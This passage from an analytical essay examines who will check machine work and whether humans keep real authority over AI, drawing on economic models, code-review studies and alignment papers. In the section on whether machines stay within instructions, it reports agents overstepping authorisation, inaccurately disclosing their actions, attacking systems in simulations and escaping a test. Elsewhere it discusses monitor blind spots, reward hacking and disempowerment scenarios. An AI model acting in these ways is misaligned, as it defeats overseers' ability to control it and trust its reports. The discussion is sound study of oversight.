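People could check the pension plan and the school only if experience rose from 10 to above 40, the feedback delay fell from 20 to below 5, or the checking budget rose from 50 to above 200.

Hiring more experienced checkers may not lower the cost of checking, because they charge more. If wages rise proportionally faster than experience, each check costs more even though it takes less time. For example, if wages grow with experience to the power of 1.5, a checker with four times the experience earns eight times as much. If that checker works four times as fast, each check costs twice as much.

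The delay is easier to shorten in some fields than in others. With good logs and monitoring tools, people can discover within days that a program is malfunctioning, but it will still take decades to learn whether a pension plan drafted today works.

A firm's budget for checking depends largely on who pays when something goes wrong. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire expert checkers in healthcare, finance and defense, where failures are expensive for the firm. If the harm falls on strangers, or comes so late that nobody can trace it, a firm saves money by skipping the check. Catalini and colleagues therefore want strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would lead firms to spend more on checking. The number of human checkers would then depend on the law as much as on how hard the work is.

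Buyers must also be able to tell that a check took place. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) applies the economist George Akerlof's account of markets with hidden quality, such as the one for used cars. If AI can produce convincing certificates for anything, genuine and fraudulent goods sell at the same price, and an honest checker can't charge for the extra work.

Catalini and colleagues expect much of the money to go to firms that insure the results of machine work, a business they call "Liability-as-a-Service". Such a firm needs enough capital to pay for failures and good records to predict them. Customers who can count on compensation may not care whether a person or a program did the checking, so growth in this business wouldn't guarantee jobs for human checkers.

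### How unchecked work does harm

Unchecked work does no harm if machines do what people intended. The model measures how closely they do so with a number called alignment, τ, between 0 and 1. Oversight raises it and a positive measurability gap lowers it, and it eventually settles at

$$\tau^{*}=\frac{T_{nm}}{T_{nm}+\eta\,\max(\Delta m,0)}$$

*T*<sub>nm</sub> is the share of human time spent steering and checking machines, and η is the speed at which machines drift from people's intentions when nobody checks them. If the gap is 0.5, as in the example, and η is 1, alignment settles at 0.5 when people spend half their time on oversight and at 0.17 when they spend a tenth.

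The harm is then

$$X_A=(1-\tau)(1-s_v)\,L_a$$

*L*<sub>a</sub> is the amount of work machines do, and *s*<sub>v</sub> here is the share of it that people can check. If machines do 1,000 units of work, people can check half of it, and alignment is 0.5, the harm is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 250 units. Catalini and colleagues call this harm a "Trojan Horse" externality because the bad work looks good when it arrives. One example is a tutoring system that scores well on student satisfaction because it gives students the answers.

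In the starting economy the gap is 0, so the formula gives a perfect alignment of 1, even though a machine is drafting pension plans that nobody checks. Catalini and colleagues defend the gap as a rough gauge that works when automation grows faster than checking. The unchecked share would have been a better gauge, since they identify it as the source of the risk.

### Why the supply of checkers may shrink

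So far experience has stayed at 10. Catalini and colleagues argue that automation will wear it down, because people become experts by doing routine work first. A junior accountant who has reconciled hundreds of accounts knows what a suspicious one looks like. If a machine reconciles them all, the firm saves a salary and in fifteen years has nobody who can tell. The paper calls this the "Missing Junior Loop" and puts it in a simple equation for the change in experience over time:

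$$\dot S = T_m + T_{sim} - d\,S$$

*T*<sub>m</sub> is the share of human time spent on measurable work, the kind machines take over. *T*<sub>sim</sub> is the share spent practicing in simulations, and *d* is the rate at which experience fades. Experience settles at (*T*<sub>m</sub> + *T*<sub>sim</sub>)/*d*. If *d* is 0.05 and people spend half their time on measurable work, it settles at 10, as in the example. If automation cuts that share to 5 percent, experience falls to 1. A quick check then requires 100 rather than 10, twice the budget, so people can no longer check anything, even the spreadsheet. To keep experience at 10, they would have to spend 45 percent of their time in simulations.

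Some evidence supports the first step of this argument. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment fell mainly in occupations where AI replaces people's work, and held steady or grew where AI helps them do it. The loss of junior jobs may lead to fewer experts, but it will take years to find out. Catalini and colleagues also cite Matt Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery, in which trainees had to learn essential skills outside their official training.

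The equation's assumption that checking teaches people nothing, implied by its leaving out time spent on oversight, seems too strong. An editor who has never published a novel still learns a good deal from twenty years of reading manuscripts. If reviewing machine work gives people even some of the experience they would have gained by doing the work themselves, the decline is slower and might stop well above 1.

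AI could also speed up training. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, says that practicing with AI could compress years of work experience into months. Catalini and colleagues see a limit to this, because a computer can also automate any task it can simulate perfectly. Simulations can teach a trainee what is already known, but the unfamiliar cases where firms would most want an expert are the hardest to simulate.

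Experts also help to automate their own work. When a lawyer corrects a machine-drafted contract, the correction shows the machine what to do next time. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the correction adds to *K*<sub>IP</sub>, which lowers the cost to automate. They call this the "Codifier's Curse". The physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria did something similar, because researchers later used those criteria to train models. Experts as a group might do better by refusing such work, but anyone who refuses loses the fee, and a competitor will probably supply the same knowledge.

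The curse is an extension to the core model, and it also partly helps checkers. The paper recommends that firms keep audited logs and records of past failures because these shorten the feedback delay. The lawyer's corrections would help the next lawyer spot a bad clause and help the machine avoid one.

### Machines that check machines

A firm that can't afford a human checker can use another AI. The cost of a check then becomes whichever is lower, the human's or the machine's:

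$$c_H^{*}(i)=\min\left(\frac{w\,t_{fb}(i)}{S},\ \frac{\xi}{K_C}\right)$$

ξ is the amount of computation a check takes. As compute grows, the machine's cost falls toward zero, so eventually every task in the example counts as checked and the measurability gap disappears from the firm's books.

Catalini and colleagues consider it a trap to have machines check machines, because a checker that resembles the machine it checks is likely to miss the same errors. Suppose a machine makes 100 mistakes and one checker catches 90 of them. A second checker with the same success rate would leave about one mistake if its blind spots were unrelated to the first checker's, but all ten if they were the same.

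To represent this, the model multiplies the drift rate η by a penalty, assumed to be much larger than 1. The paper gives no measured value for the penalty. If it were 10, alignment in the earlier example would settle at 0.09 instead of 0.5. The penalty has an effect only if the gap in the formula still counts only what people can check. Otherwise the gap is zero, and multiplying it by the penalty still gives zero.

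In Zhou's experiment, judges from different model families often accepted the same wrong answers. This shows that shared blind spots are a real problem, though it doesn't supply the missing number. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three requirements for a checker. Its verdicts must track the truth, checking must take much less work than producing the answer, and a model trained against the checker must not learn to fool it. The paper finds such checkers only where formal rules apply, as in proofs, running programs and games. Elsewhere, it predicts that every substitute, including human raters, will fail the third requirement under enough pressure. Replacing an AI judge with a person would therefore not be enough to make the check safe.

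There are also good arguments for letting machines check machines, since a checker can be a completely different kind of program from the one it checks. In an account Clark quotes, the startup Physical Superintelligence reported that its AI system had proved a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008, and that the proof checker Lean had accepted the proof. Lean follows fixed rules and was not trained on the model's data. Catalini and colleagues accept such cases of "easy verification," in which people can use a proof or a predicted protein shape without knowing how the machine found it, as long as the result is easy to check.

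Even a mediocre judge can be useful for choosing among answers. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* considers a judge whose scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality and who picks the best of *N* answers. The expected quality of the winner, measured in standard deviations above the average answer, is

$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}[\max\nolimits_N]$$

where E[max<sub>N</sub>] is what a perfect judge would achieve. With a correlation of 0.5, the judge should therefore deliver half of the possible improvement. In a simulation with 4,096 answers it delivered 50.2 percent. This holds for picking from a fixed set of answers, whereas training a model against the same judge can lead to reward hacking.

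The strongest argument against human checkers is that looking for mistakes is itself a cognitive task, so a superintelligent system would be better at it than people are. An experienced person can foresee how a pension plan will turn out, but such a system could presumably foresee it better. The case for human checkers then has to rest on distrust, because people may not know whether a machine checker is aligned with their interests. This is consistent with the model, in which the harm vanishes when alignment is perfect, no matter how little people check. But a distrustful person must still be able to notice when something is wrong, which gets harder as the work gets further beyond their abilities.

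People may be able to usefully check only a small part of a machine's output. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper about software built by AI agents, distinguishes two ways a passed test can mislead. The written requirements may differ from what people wanted, and the test's model of the world may differ from the world itself. Mathematics avoids the second problem because the formal system is the world in question. In other fields, any checker faces both. The paper assigns the first problem to accountable human judgment and the second to realistic testing, which is often expensive but doesn't have to involve people.

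The certification of the Riemann proof fits this division, since experts vetted the statement and programs checked the proof. The goals of most real projects don't fit in one line, so a person would have more to check and would be less sure they had checked the right thing.

### Evidence from code review

Software companies have the best records of what happens when machines produce more than people can check. Developers usually submit new code as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read, discuss and approve before it is merged into a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April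 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when AI was writing about 90 percent of the changes.

Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to handle. The company covered the rest of the reviewing mostly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
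| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. These figures complicate the model, which treats a task as either checked or unchecked, because an approval without comment may follow an hour of careful reading or only a glance.

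The share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from 89 to 68 percent, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many as before. So far, AI has created more checking work for people at this company than it has taken away.

The drop in human review did not visibly hurt quality. The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden decline, but warn that such measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. The result fits the model, which predicts damage only after a delay, but it also fits the simpler explanation that much of the earlier human review was unnecessary. Records of failures over several more years could help tell the two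 apart.

The bottleneck at this company also differs from the one in the formula. Reviewers ran out of hours to read code, whereas the formula's cost to verify rises with the time until it's known whether the work was right. Catalini and colleagues expect firms with overloaded checkers to check only a sample of the work, but their equation for this cost doesn't include the amount of work waiting.

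This was one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and its developers chose when to start using the tools. Open-source software gives a more varied picture. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organizations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, but the difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors with the strongest signs of automation, whom the study calls fleet operators, the rate was only about 50 percent before AI agents came into use and then fell below 30 percent.

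*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person together with an AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code had these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for pull requests written by people alone. A newcomer's work would normally seem to need more checking, so the effort of checking can't be the only thing that determines whose work gets checked.

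Reviewers also use AI to keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79 percent of developers used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, while only 13 to 23 percent let it post comments on its own. This supports Catalini and colleagues' hope that better tools will let each expert check more. But 89 percent also reported checking whether AI comments on the pull requests they review were valid, so the tools save reviewers time but also add to what they have to check.

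### Judgment, checking and joint work

Other economists expect people's lasting contribution to be judgment. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb compare AI to a "bicycle for the mind", which takes its rider further. According to Catalini and colleagues, they credit people with noticing where something could be better and knowing which action suits which situation. Both abilities become more valuable because AI replaces the effort and skill of carrying out the work. A machine working alone must rely on judgments that somebody specified in advance. The resulting loss, the "flexibility gap", makes full automation less likely as the tools improve.

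Catalini and colleagues reply that this gap will shrink. An agent that keeps learning and can simulate the consequences of its actions could find its own opportunities and decide how to act on them. They think checking will remain human work for longer because it takes human time. A manager who can judge one agent's work well can't judge the work of a hundred agents at once.

The disagreement is mostly about how good machine judgment will get, and a superintelligence would by definition have better judgment than people. Skill in judgment would then pass to machines, but so would skill in checking. Catalini and colleagues partly avoid this conclusion by how they classify tasks. Once a machine can do a check, such as running a set of tests, it counts as ordinary machine work in their model. Human checking is whatever remains, so by definition the category can't disappear, though it could become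 very small. They call the remaining human roles precarious. Besides checking, these include exploring areas where nobody can estimate the odds and settling conflicts between values, which is a matter of who has the right to decide. They also expect people to earn a living from status and human connection.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) is more optimistic in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk he gave on July 9 at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. He thinks AI will change jobs radically but mostly amplify what people can do. He also thinks no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work, because an invention has to become a product, people have to start using it, and organizations then have to change how they operate. In an earlier set of slides, Narayanan wrote that "Adoption happens at human speed". The company that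 He and colleagues studied is a fair example. Announcing the target changed little by itself, and a developer's output rose by about 12 percent on first using AI but doubled only after about nine months of use.

Narayanan ends with a vision of "co-superintelligence", in which people and AI achieve more together than people do now. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) similarly proposes that developers build systems that work well with human researchers on AI research, from the first idea to the experiment, instead of systems that improve themselves alone. Weston and Foerster think this would be safer and easier to achieve.

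Joint work will last on its merits only if a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone. That is plausible while each catches mistakes the other misses, but doubtful once the machine is better at practically everything, because the person's corrections would then often make the result worse. Employers or governments could still require a human partner for safety, as Weston and Foerster might want, but the job would then depend on that requirement rather than on the person improving the work.

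Narayanan limits his forecast in a similar way, saying it holds unless something breaks the pattern of past technologies, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. He advises people to build skills, judgment and taste until then, because those who rush to get rich before their skills lose value may miss the best time in history to learn. Even if AI becomes superintelligent, that advice may still be good for the years before.

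## Deciding aims: when human authority over machines is real

Even if machines become better than people at both doing work and checking it, people could still decide what the work is for. Suppose a town inherits enough money for a swimming pool or a library, but not both. A machine might predict better than any resident how many people would use each building, what it would cost to run and which one would leave the town happier. But this choice is settled by the people with the authority to make it, so a forecast can't replace the residents' vote. If the machine orders the pool they would have voted for, they get the same pool without having chosen it.

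Skill still matters, because a town that votes for a pool without knowing the site floods has chosen badly. The value of the right to choose depends on whether people understand what they are choosing, whether machines follow the choice, and whether carrying it out keeps people alive.

### Whether a human has to set the goal

*The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that human judgment is a structural requirement for any AI system that serves human purposes. In the paper, an "anchor" is the point where outside information or an authorized standard enters an autonomous system, and a "principal" is the person or institution with the right to set or revise the system's goal. The paper sorts tasks into five tiers by how well anyone can check the output, how long the work takes and how irreversible it is, how much people dispute the goal, and how much somebody has to answer for the result.

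| Tier | Examples | Where outside judgment enters |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanically verifiable | Checking proofs, reconciling payments | In writing and reviewing the specification beforehand |
| Statistically auditable | Recommending products, sorting content | In designing the audits and choosing the samples |
| Long and open-ended | Driving, running automated operations | At checkpoints and before irreversible actions |
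| Goal-generating | Research agendas, policy goals, school curricula | In setting and revising the goal, with AI as adviser |
| Needing an answerable person | Medical sign-off, court decisions | In the final signature |

The output of a goal-generating task can't be checked yet, because nobody has settled the goal to check it against. In the paper's account, AI may analyze the options and give advice, but the principal decides. The paper also distinguishes clarifying a goal from changing it. If a town wants a pool and the machine asks whether it is for children or competitive swimmers, the answer only adds information. If the machine concludes that the town needs a library and builds one, it has changed the goal, which only the town has the right to do.

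The paper's formal results support a weaker conclusion than the one in its title. One proof concerns two runs of a system that leave identical records, even though the system kept to its goal in only one of them. No monitor that reads only the record can tell the two apart. The paper's example is a list of references, where a made-up entry can look exactly like a real one until someone searches the literature. The missing information has to come from outside the record, but a program can search the literature as well as a person can, and by the paper's own account, data, sensors and other programs can do such work.

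Another proof shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible system, whether that system will keep its goal forever. This result would give people a special role only if they could do what no algorithm can, which the paper acknowledges needs a separate argument.

The human role is a premise of the paper, because it considers only AI that serves human purposes, and those have to come from people. It also allows the principal to be an institution, which machines could in principle staff entirely, and it leaves society to judge whether a principal's standards are legitimate. The argument therefore establishes that somebody with the right to set the goal must set it. A machine that chose its own goals would not contradict the proofs, but it would be outside the paper's scope.

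The reason for giving the decision to a human has to come from elsewhere. The residents have a claim to choose between the pool and the library because they will live with the result. But this is a claim about what ought to happen, so we can't infer from it whether people will actually keep the decision.

Even if human judgment always remains necessary, it might take up very little human time. *The Ineliminable Anchor* calculates how many steps a system may take between checks. If each step is correct with a probability of at least *p*, given that the earlier ones were, and the chance of an error-free stretch must be at least τ, the longest stretch is

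$$L^{*}=\left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

With τ at 0.5, a system that gets 95 percent of its steps right can take 13 steps between checks. That rises to 68 steps at 99 percent and 692 at 99.9 percent. Machines can also do many of the checks. People could end up making a few large decisions, far apart, about work they seldom look at.

### The right to decide and control over what happens

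A town council can hold the right to decide and still have little influence over what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997) model this gap in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, calling the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board. Those executives, in turn, often approve whatever their divisions propose.

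In the model, a principal hires an agent to look for a project. Some of the possible projects would be disastrous, so a person who knows nothing about them does better to choose none than to pick one blindly. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent learns it with probability *e*. There are then three possible outcomes:

- With probability *E*, the principal knows enough to pick the project that is best for her.
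- With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, only the agent knows. He proposes his own favorite, and she approves it because she would otherwise get nothing.
- With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*), neither knows, and nothing happens.

If the principal's best project is worth *B* to her, the agent's favorite is worth α*B* to her on average. The number α measures how far their interests agree, and it is 1 when the agent's favorite is always as good for her as her own. Her expected payoff is

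$$u_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha\,B - g_P(E)$$

where *g*<sub>P</sub>(*E*) is what it costs her to become informed.

Now make the council the principal and a superintelligent adviser the agent. Suppose the council understands 5 percent of the decisions before it and the adviser understands 99 percent. The council chooses for itself in 5 percent of cases. The adviser in effect decides in 0.95 × 0.99, or 94 percent, and the remaining 1 percent come to nothing. Leaving aside the cost of study, the council's result depends mostly on α:

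| Agreement of interests, α | Council's payoff, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 14% |

The council gains less from studying harder than from having a better-disposed adviser. When α is 0.5, doubling the share of decisions the council understands, from 5 to 10 percent, raises its payoff from 52 to 55 percent. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 instead raises the payoff to 61 percent.

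A council that approves 94 percent of proposals without understanding them is behaving sensibly in this model, because Aghion and Tirole assume that α is above zero. If the adviser's favorites harmed the town on average, the council would do better to refuse everything it had not understood, leaving only the 5 percent it could decide for itself. That veto would protect the town from a hostile adviser, but the council would first have to detect the hostility, and it would give up nearly everything the machine could do for it.

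The agent also influences the decisions that the principal makes herself, because in the model the side without formal authority chooses which of the projects it has studied to mention. For example, an adviser who has studied a pool, a library and a flood wall can keep the flood wall off the agenda by describing only the other two.

The model fits the choice of means better than the choice of aims. A resident needs an engineer to tell her whether a pool will leak, but she can tell for herself whether she would rather swim than read. On questions like that, people know more than the 5 percent suggests, provided machines have not shaped what they want. But most aims depend partly on facts. The choice between a pool and a library depends on running costs, public health and what else the money could buy, and the adviser knows more about all of these.

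Aghion and Tirole list conditions that give subordinates more real authority, including an overloaded superior, urgent decisions and multiple superiors. Machines that produce thousands of proposals a day would overload a council. But a superior can let small matters pass and build a reputation for stepping in on important ones, so the 5 percent that a council studies might include most of what matters. Organizations can bring interests closer together through recruitment, training and rules about what subordinates may do. Similarly, people can train an AI model to share their aims and limit which systems it can reach.

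More human intervention doesn't always improve decisions. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. It also warns that a person who has to sign off without enough evidence, time or power can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for what they couldn't control. A law that reserves a decision for a person may therefore give them only formal authority over it.

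### What people say they would delegate

People may also give up real authority willingly. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 US adults with experience of AI how much of a task they would give to a system that could do all of it. The survey ran from April to July 2026 and covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, with each person rating one randomly chosen task from every area. People wanted to hand over the entire task in 15 percent of the 2,601 ratings, none of it in 16 percent, and part of it in the rest.

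| Area | Average, from 0 (none) to 4 (all) | Would delegate none | Would delegate all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Travel had the highest average of the nine areas and mental health the lowest. Creative work, medicine and professional work fell just below 2.

Trust in the AI had the strongest link with delegation. With the other measured factors held equal, one more point of trust on a five-point scale went with 0.47 of a point more delegation. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted to delegate more of it, while those who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate slightly less. Whether a task's results affected a person's identity or long-term well-being made no detectable difference with the other factors held equal. This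 counts against the hope that people will automatically keep for themselves the tasks that matter most to their identity.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked how the AI should do the task, and coded 2,156 answers. About 66 percent asked for help or collaboration, 48 percent asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and 26 percent asked for both. One person wanted an agent to coordinate available times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and people keep the final say. Their evidence that people want the final say is thin, because only 8.8 percent of the answers explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or veto what the AI did. Others may have taken that right for granted, since the question didn't mention it.

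The respondents were friendlier to AI than most of the public, and they rated imagined tasks, few of which involved choosing aims. The survey also cannot show whether trust leads people to delegate. If it does, people will delegate more as machines prove reliable. Wheeler and colleagues begin with an imagined woman whose agent has drafted an email, rebooked a flight, found a forgotten subscription and planned dinner. She approves all four with a tap. She has formal authority over each decision, but if she taps without reading, the agent has real authority over all of them.

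### Whether machines stay within their instructions

Aghion and Tirole assume that the principal can always overrule the agent. They also quote an older definition by the economist Herbert Simon, under which a boss has authority only within the worker's "area of acceptance", the range of orders the worker is willing to follow. An employer can usually replace a worker who refuses, but people might not be able to replace a system that runs their power grid and is smarter than they are.

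Tests in 2026 showed that developers can't yet take this acceptance for granted. In late September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long tasks with little supervision. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorized without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that Astra behaved deceptively more often than the earlier model.

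The new model had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. An agent has to get past some obstacles to be useful, but others are limits that somebody set on purpose. At the end of September, OpenAI planned to look for the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

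Other models had similar problems. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the already released GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. In a real incident on September 20, another OpenAI model reached a public chatbot during training, although it was supposed to work offline. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training and other tool-using work with its most capable models. In an earlier incident, OpenAI agents left a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

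These cases don't show machines seeking power for its own sake. Digital Trends describes the agents that reached Hugging Face as trying to complete their assignment. The press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra all draw on one Wall Street Journal report and give no failure rates, so it is hard to judge how often the model overstepped. OpenAI did withhold the model, so in this case people had real as well as formal authority, because they could test the model and recognize what was wrong. That is why inaccurate reports are troubling. In Aghion and Tirole's formula, the principal either is informed or knows that she isn't, but a principal who believes a false report is misinformed and doesn't know it.

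One argument holds that a well-meaning machine would defer willingly. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites the Off-Switch Game, a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the model, a robot that is unsure whether its action serves a person's goal does better if it leaves the person able to switch it off, provided the person judges correctly. Suppose an action would either help the person by 10 units or harm them by 10, and the robot is 90 percent sure that it would help. Acting without asking gives an expected gain of 8 units, while deferring gives 9, because the person would stop the action if it were harmful.

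| The robot | Expected benefit to the person |
|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 |
| Defers to someone who is always right | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Defers to someone who is right 80 percent of the time | 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 7 |

The robot should defer to a person who always judges correctly, but it does more good by not asking one who is right 80 percent of the time. The further machines surpass people, the less reason this argument gives them to defer, even if they care only about people's interests. Developers who want a superintelligent system to defer would have to make it respect people's right to choose even when it expects them to choose badly.

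### Obedient helpers and dying colonies

Machines that defer perfectly could still fail to keep people alive. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, explores this possibility through an analogy. He points out that nobody can give an example of an option humans could not have dreamed of. He therefore imagines humans who serve ants, doing what the ants want in terms the ants could grasp, and writes short memoirs for them.

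In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for ant colonies and spear anteaters. They do both well but never study anything else, so when a disease kills the ants in large numbers, they have no idea what to do. In another memoir, they have learned about infection in their spare time and soon identify a fungus, but their work for the ants is still limited to building bridges and spearing anteaters. In a third, they may act on what they know, but only in ways an ant could recognize. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal treatment, because it is too far beyond an ant's understanding. The colonies collapse in all three memoirs, even though the humans are loyal.

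Giving the helpers more freedom causes different problems. Humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters as their reward breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies. Humans who treat the ant hill as sacred spread across the galaxy to protect it, while the ants never learn that other planets exist. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what the ants would want if they understood modern physics. It decides that some of them would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, and the ants have no way to object.

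Conitzer considers the possibility that machines will surpass people by less than people surpass ants, so that people could still follow what was going on if they tried hard enough. He doubts that anyone can be confident of this, since humans appeared only recently and, after a century, still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics. He also considers that people might decide some of these futures are good enough. The ants with the sacred hill are at least safe, although they miss most of what the universe offers.

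Another reply is that people would have a lasting role because a machine might understand physics and neuroscience perfectly but have no access to what it is like to be human. It would then need people to tell it. Supplying that knowledge would make people a source of information, but would not in itself give them authority.

If there are objective facts about right and wrong, a superintelligent system might discover them, and people could leave decisions to it with less fear. Conitzer objects that the objectively right thing might be to let humanity gradually die out in favor of a society of lizards. People who would object to that outcome want more from a machine than moral correctness.

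The analogy is also weaker than it looks because people can approve a treatment they don't understand. A patient who could never perform an operation can still consent to it, because she knows what it is for and has some evidence that the surgeon is good. Unlike the ants, people could tell their helpers to use whatever kills the fungus. They would still have to say what else the cure must leave intact, and the sacred ant hill shows how badly a machine might interpret such an instruction. A patient can also compare surgeons, but people judging a superintelligent machine might have only other machines to consult.

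A 2004 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, resembles the ants' Council. He suggested that a superintelligent system should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. People would then not have to write a complete list of instructions. But nobody knows how to work out what such a volition contains, partly because people's wants change as they learn what is possible. People seem to want control over their own lives. If their extrapolated volition still included that wish, a machine pursuing it would have to hand some decisions back to them, including decisions it would make better.

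### Survival without authority

The ants died even though their helpers obeyed them, and people might survive under machines that don't obey them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, describes this as likely if current AI development soon leads to systems that can advance technology without human help. People would live well, but on a tiny share of the available resources, with no prospect of ever getting more. According to the essay, about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, and machines would probably take almost all of them.

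Its argument starts with why humans harm other species. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people extract something from them, and wild species often die out because preserving them takes substantial resources. A mature superintelligence would have no use for people, so it would have no reason to exploit them. Once its advantage was overwhelming, it could keep them alive and comfortable with almost none of its resources, so even slight concern for their welfare would be enough. According to the essay, training on human writing or partly successful alignment might produce such concern. The essay compares this to how people would probably treat an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses if preserving it took few resources and was completely safe.

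The essay states that its conclusion depends on that slight concern. One commenter calls the balance very fragile, because a little less concern would lead to extinction and a little more would lead machines to share power. Another borrows a comparison from Yudkowsky, in which machines surround the sun with solar collectors. Leaving a sliver of light for Earth would be like a billionaire giving up a couple of dollars, but billionaires don't do that for everyone who could use the money. Those on the essay's side answer that humanity as a whole is much harder to overlook than one person in need, and that people do spend some money on endangered species. Critics respond by pointing to the species people let die out and to how people have treated indigenous peoples. Both sides are using human behavior to guess at the motives of machines that don't yet exist.

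Timing is also a problem, because preserving humanity may require little sacrifice in the long run but a large one at the moment when machines want to convert the Earth's surface into computing capacity. In reply to this objection, the essay grants that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone now living die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. The essay would count this as the survival of humanity's future, though for the people alive at the time it would be no different from extinction.

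If the milder version came true, people could still choose aims. The essay holds that living in a world run by a superintelligence need not take away their decisions, just as living under the laws of physics doesn't. Residents could vote for a pool, and it might well get built. But they would have swapped roles with the machines in Aghion and Tirole's model. They would control their own affairs only as long as a better-informed superior chose not to intervene, and they would have no enforceable right against it.

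## Whether people's preferences and narratives stay their own

If machines have shaped what a town's residents want, the residents may have little say in whether to build a swimming pool or a library, even if they keep the right to choose. The proposed division of labor assumes that machines only serve preferences people already have.

### Preferences as the standard for machines

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, turned this idea into a design rule in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and summarizes it in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Developers normally give a machine an objective, and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. Russell considers this unworkable for very capable machines, because people can seldom state what they want completely and correctly. He proposes three principles instead:

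1. The machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, it is unsure what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes, in the end, from how people behave.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean everything a person might care about, however far in the future. Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that its user, Alice, cares most about health or most about taste. It expects a health-minded person to order salad 90 percent of the time and a taste-minded person 30 percent. When Alice orders salad, the probability that she is health-minded rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75 percent. The assistant is still unsure, so it has a reason to ask before throwing out her cookies and to let her stop it, as in the Off-Switch Game. Russell adds that such a machine will tend to leave things alone when it doesn't know their value to people.

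He justifies the first principle by saying that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not. But he lists changeable preferences as an open problem, because a machine might change what people want to make them easier to satisfy.

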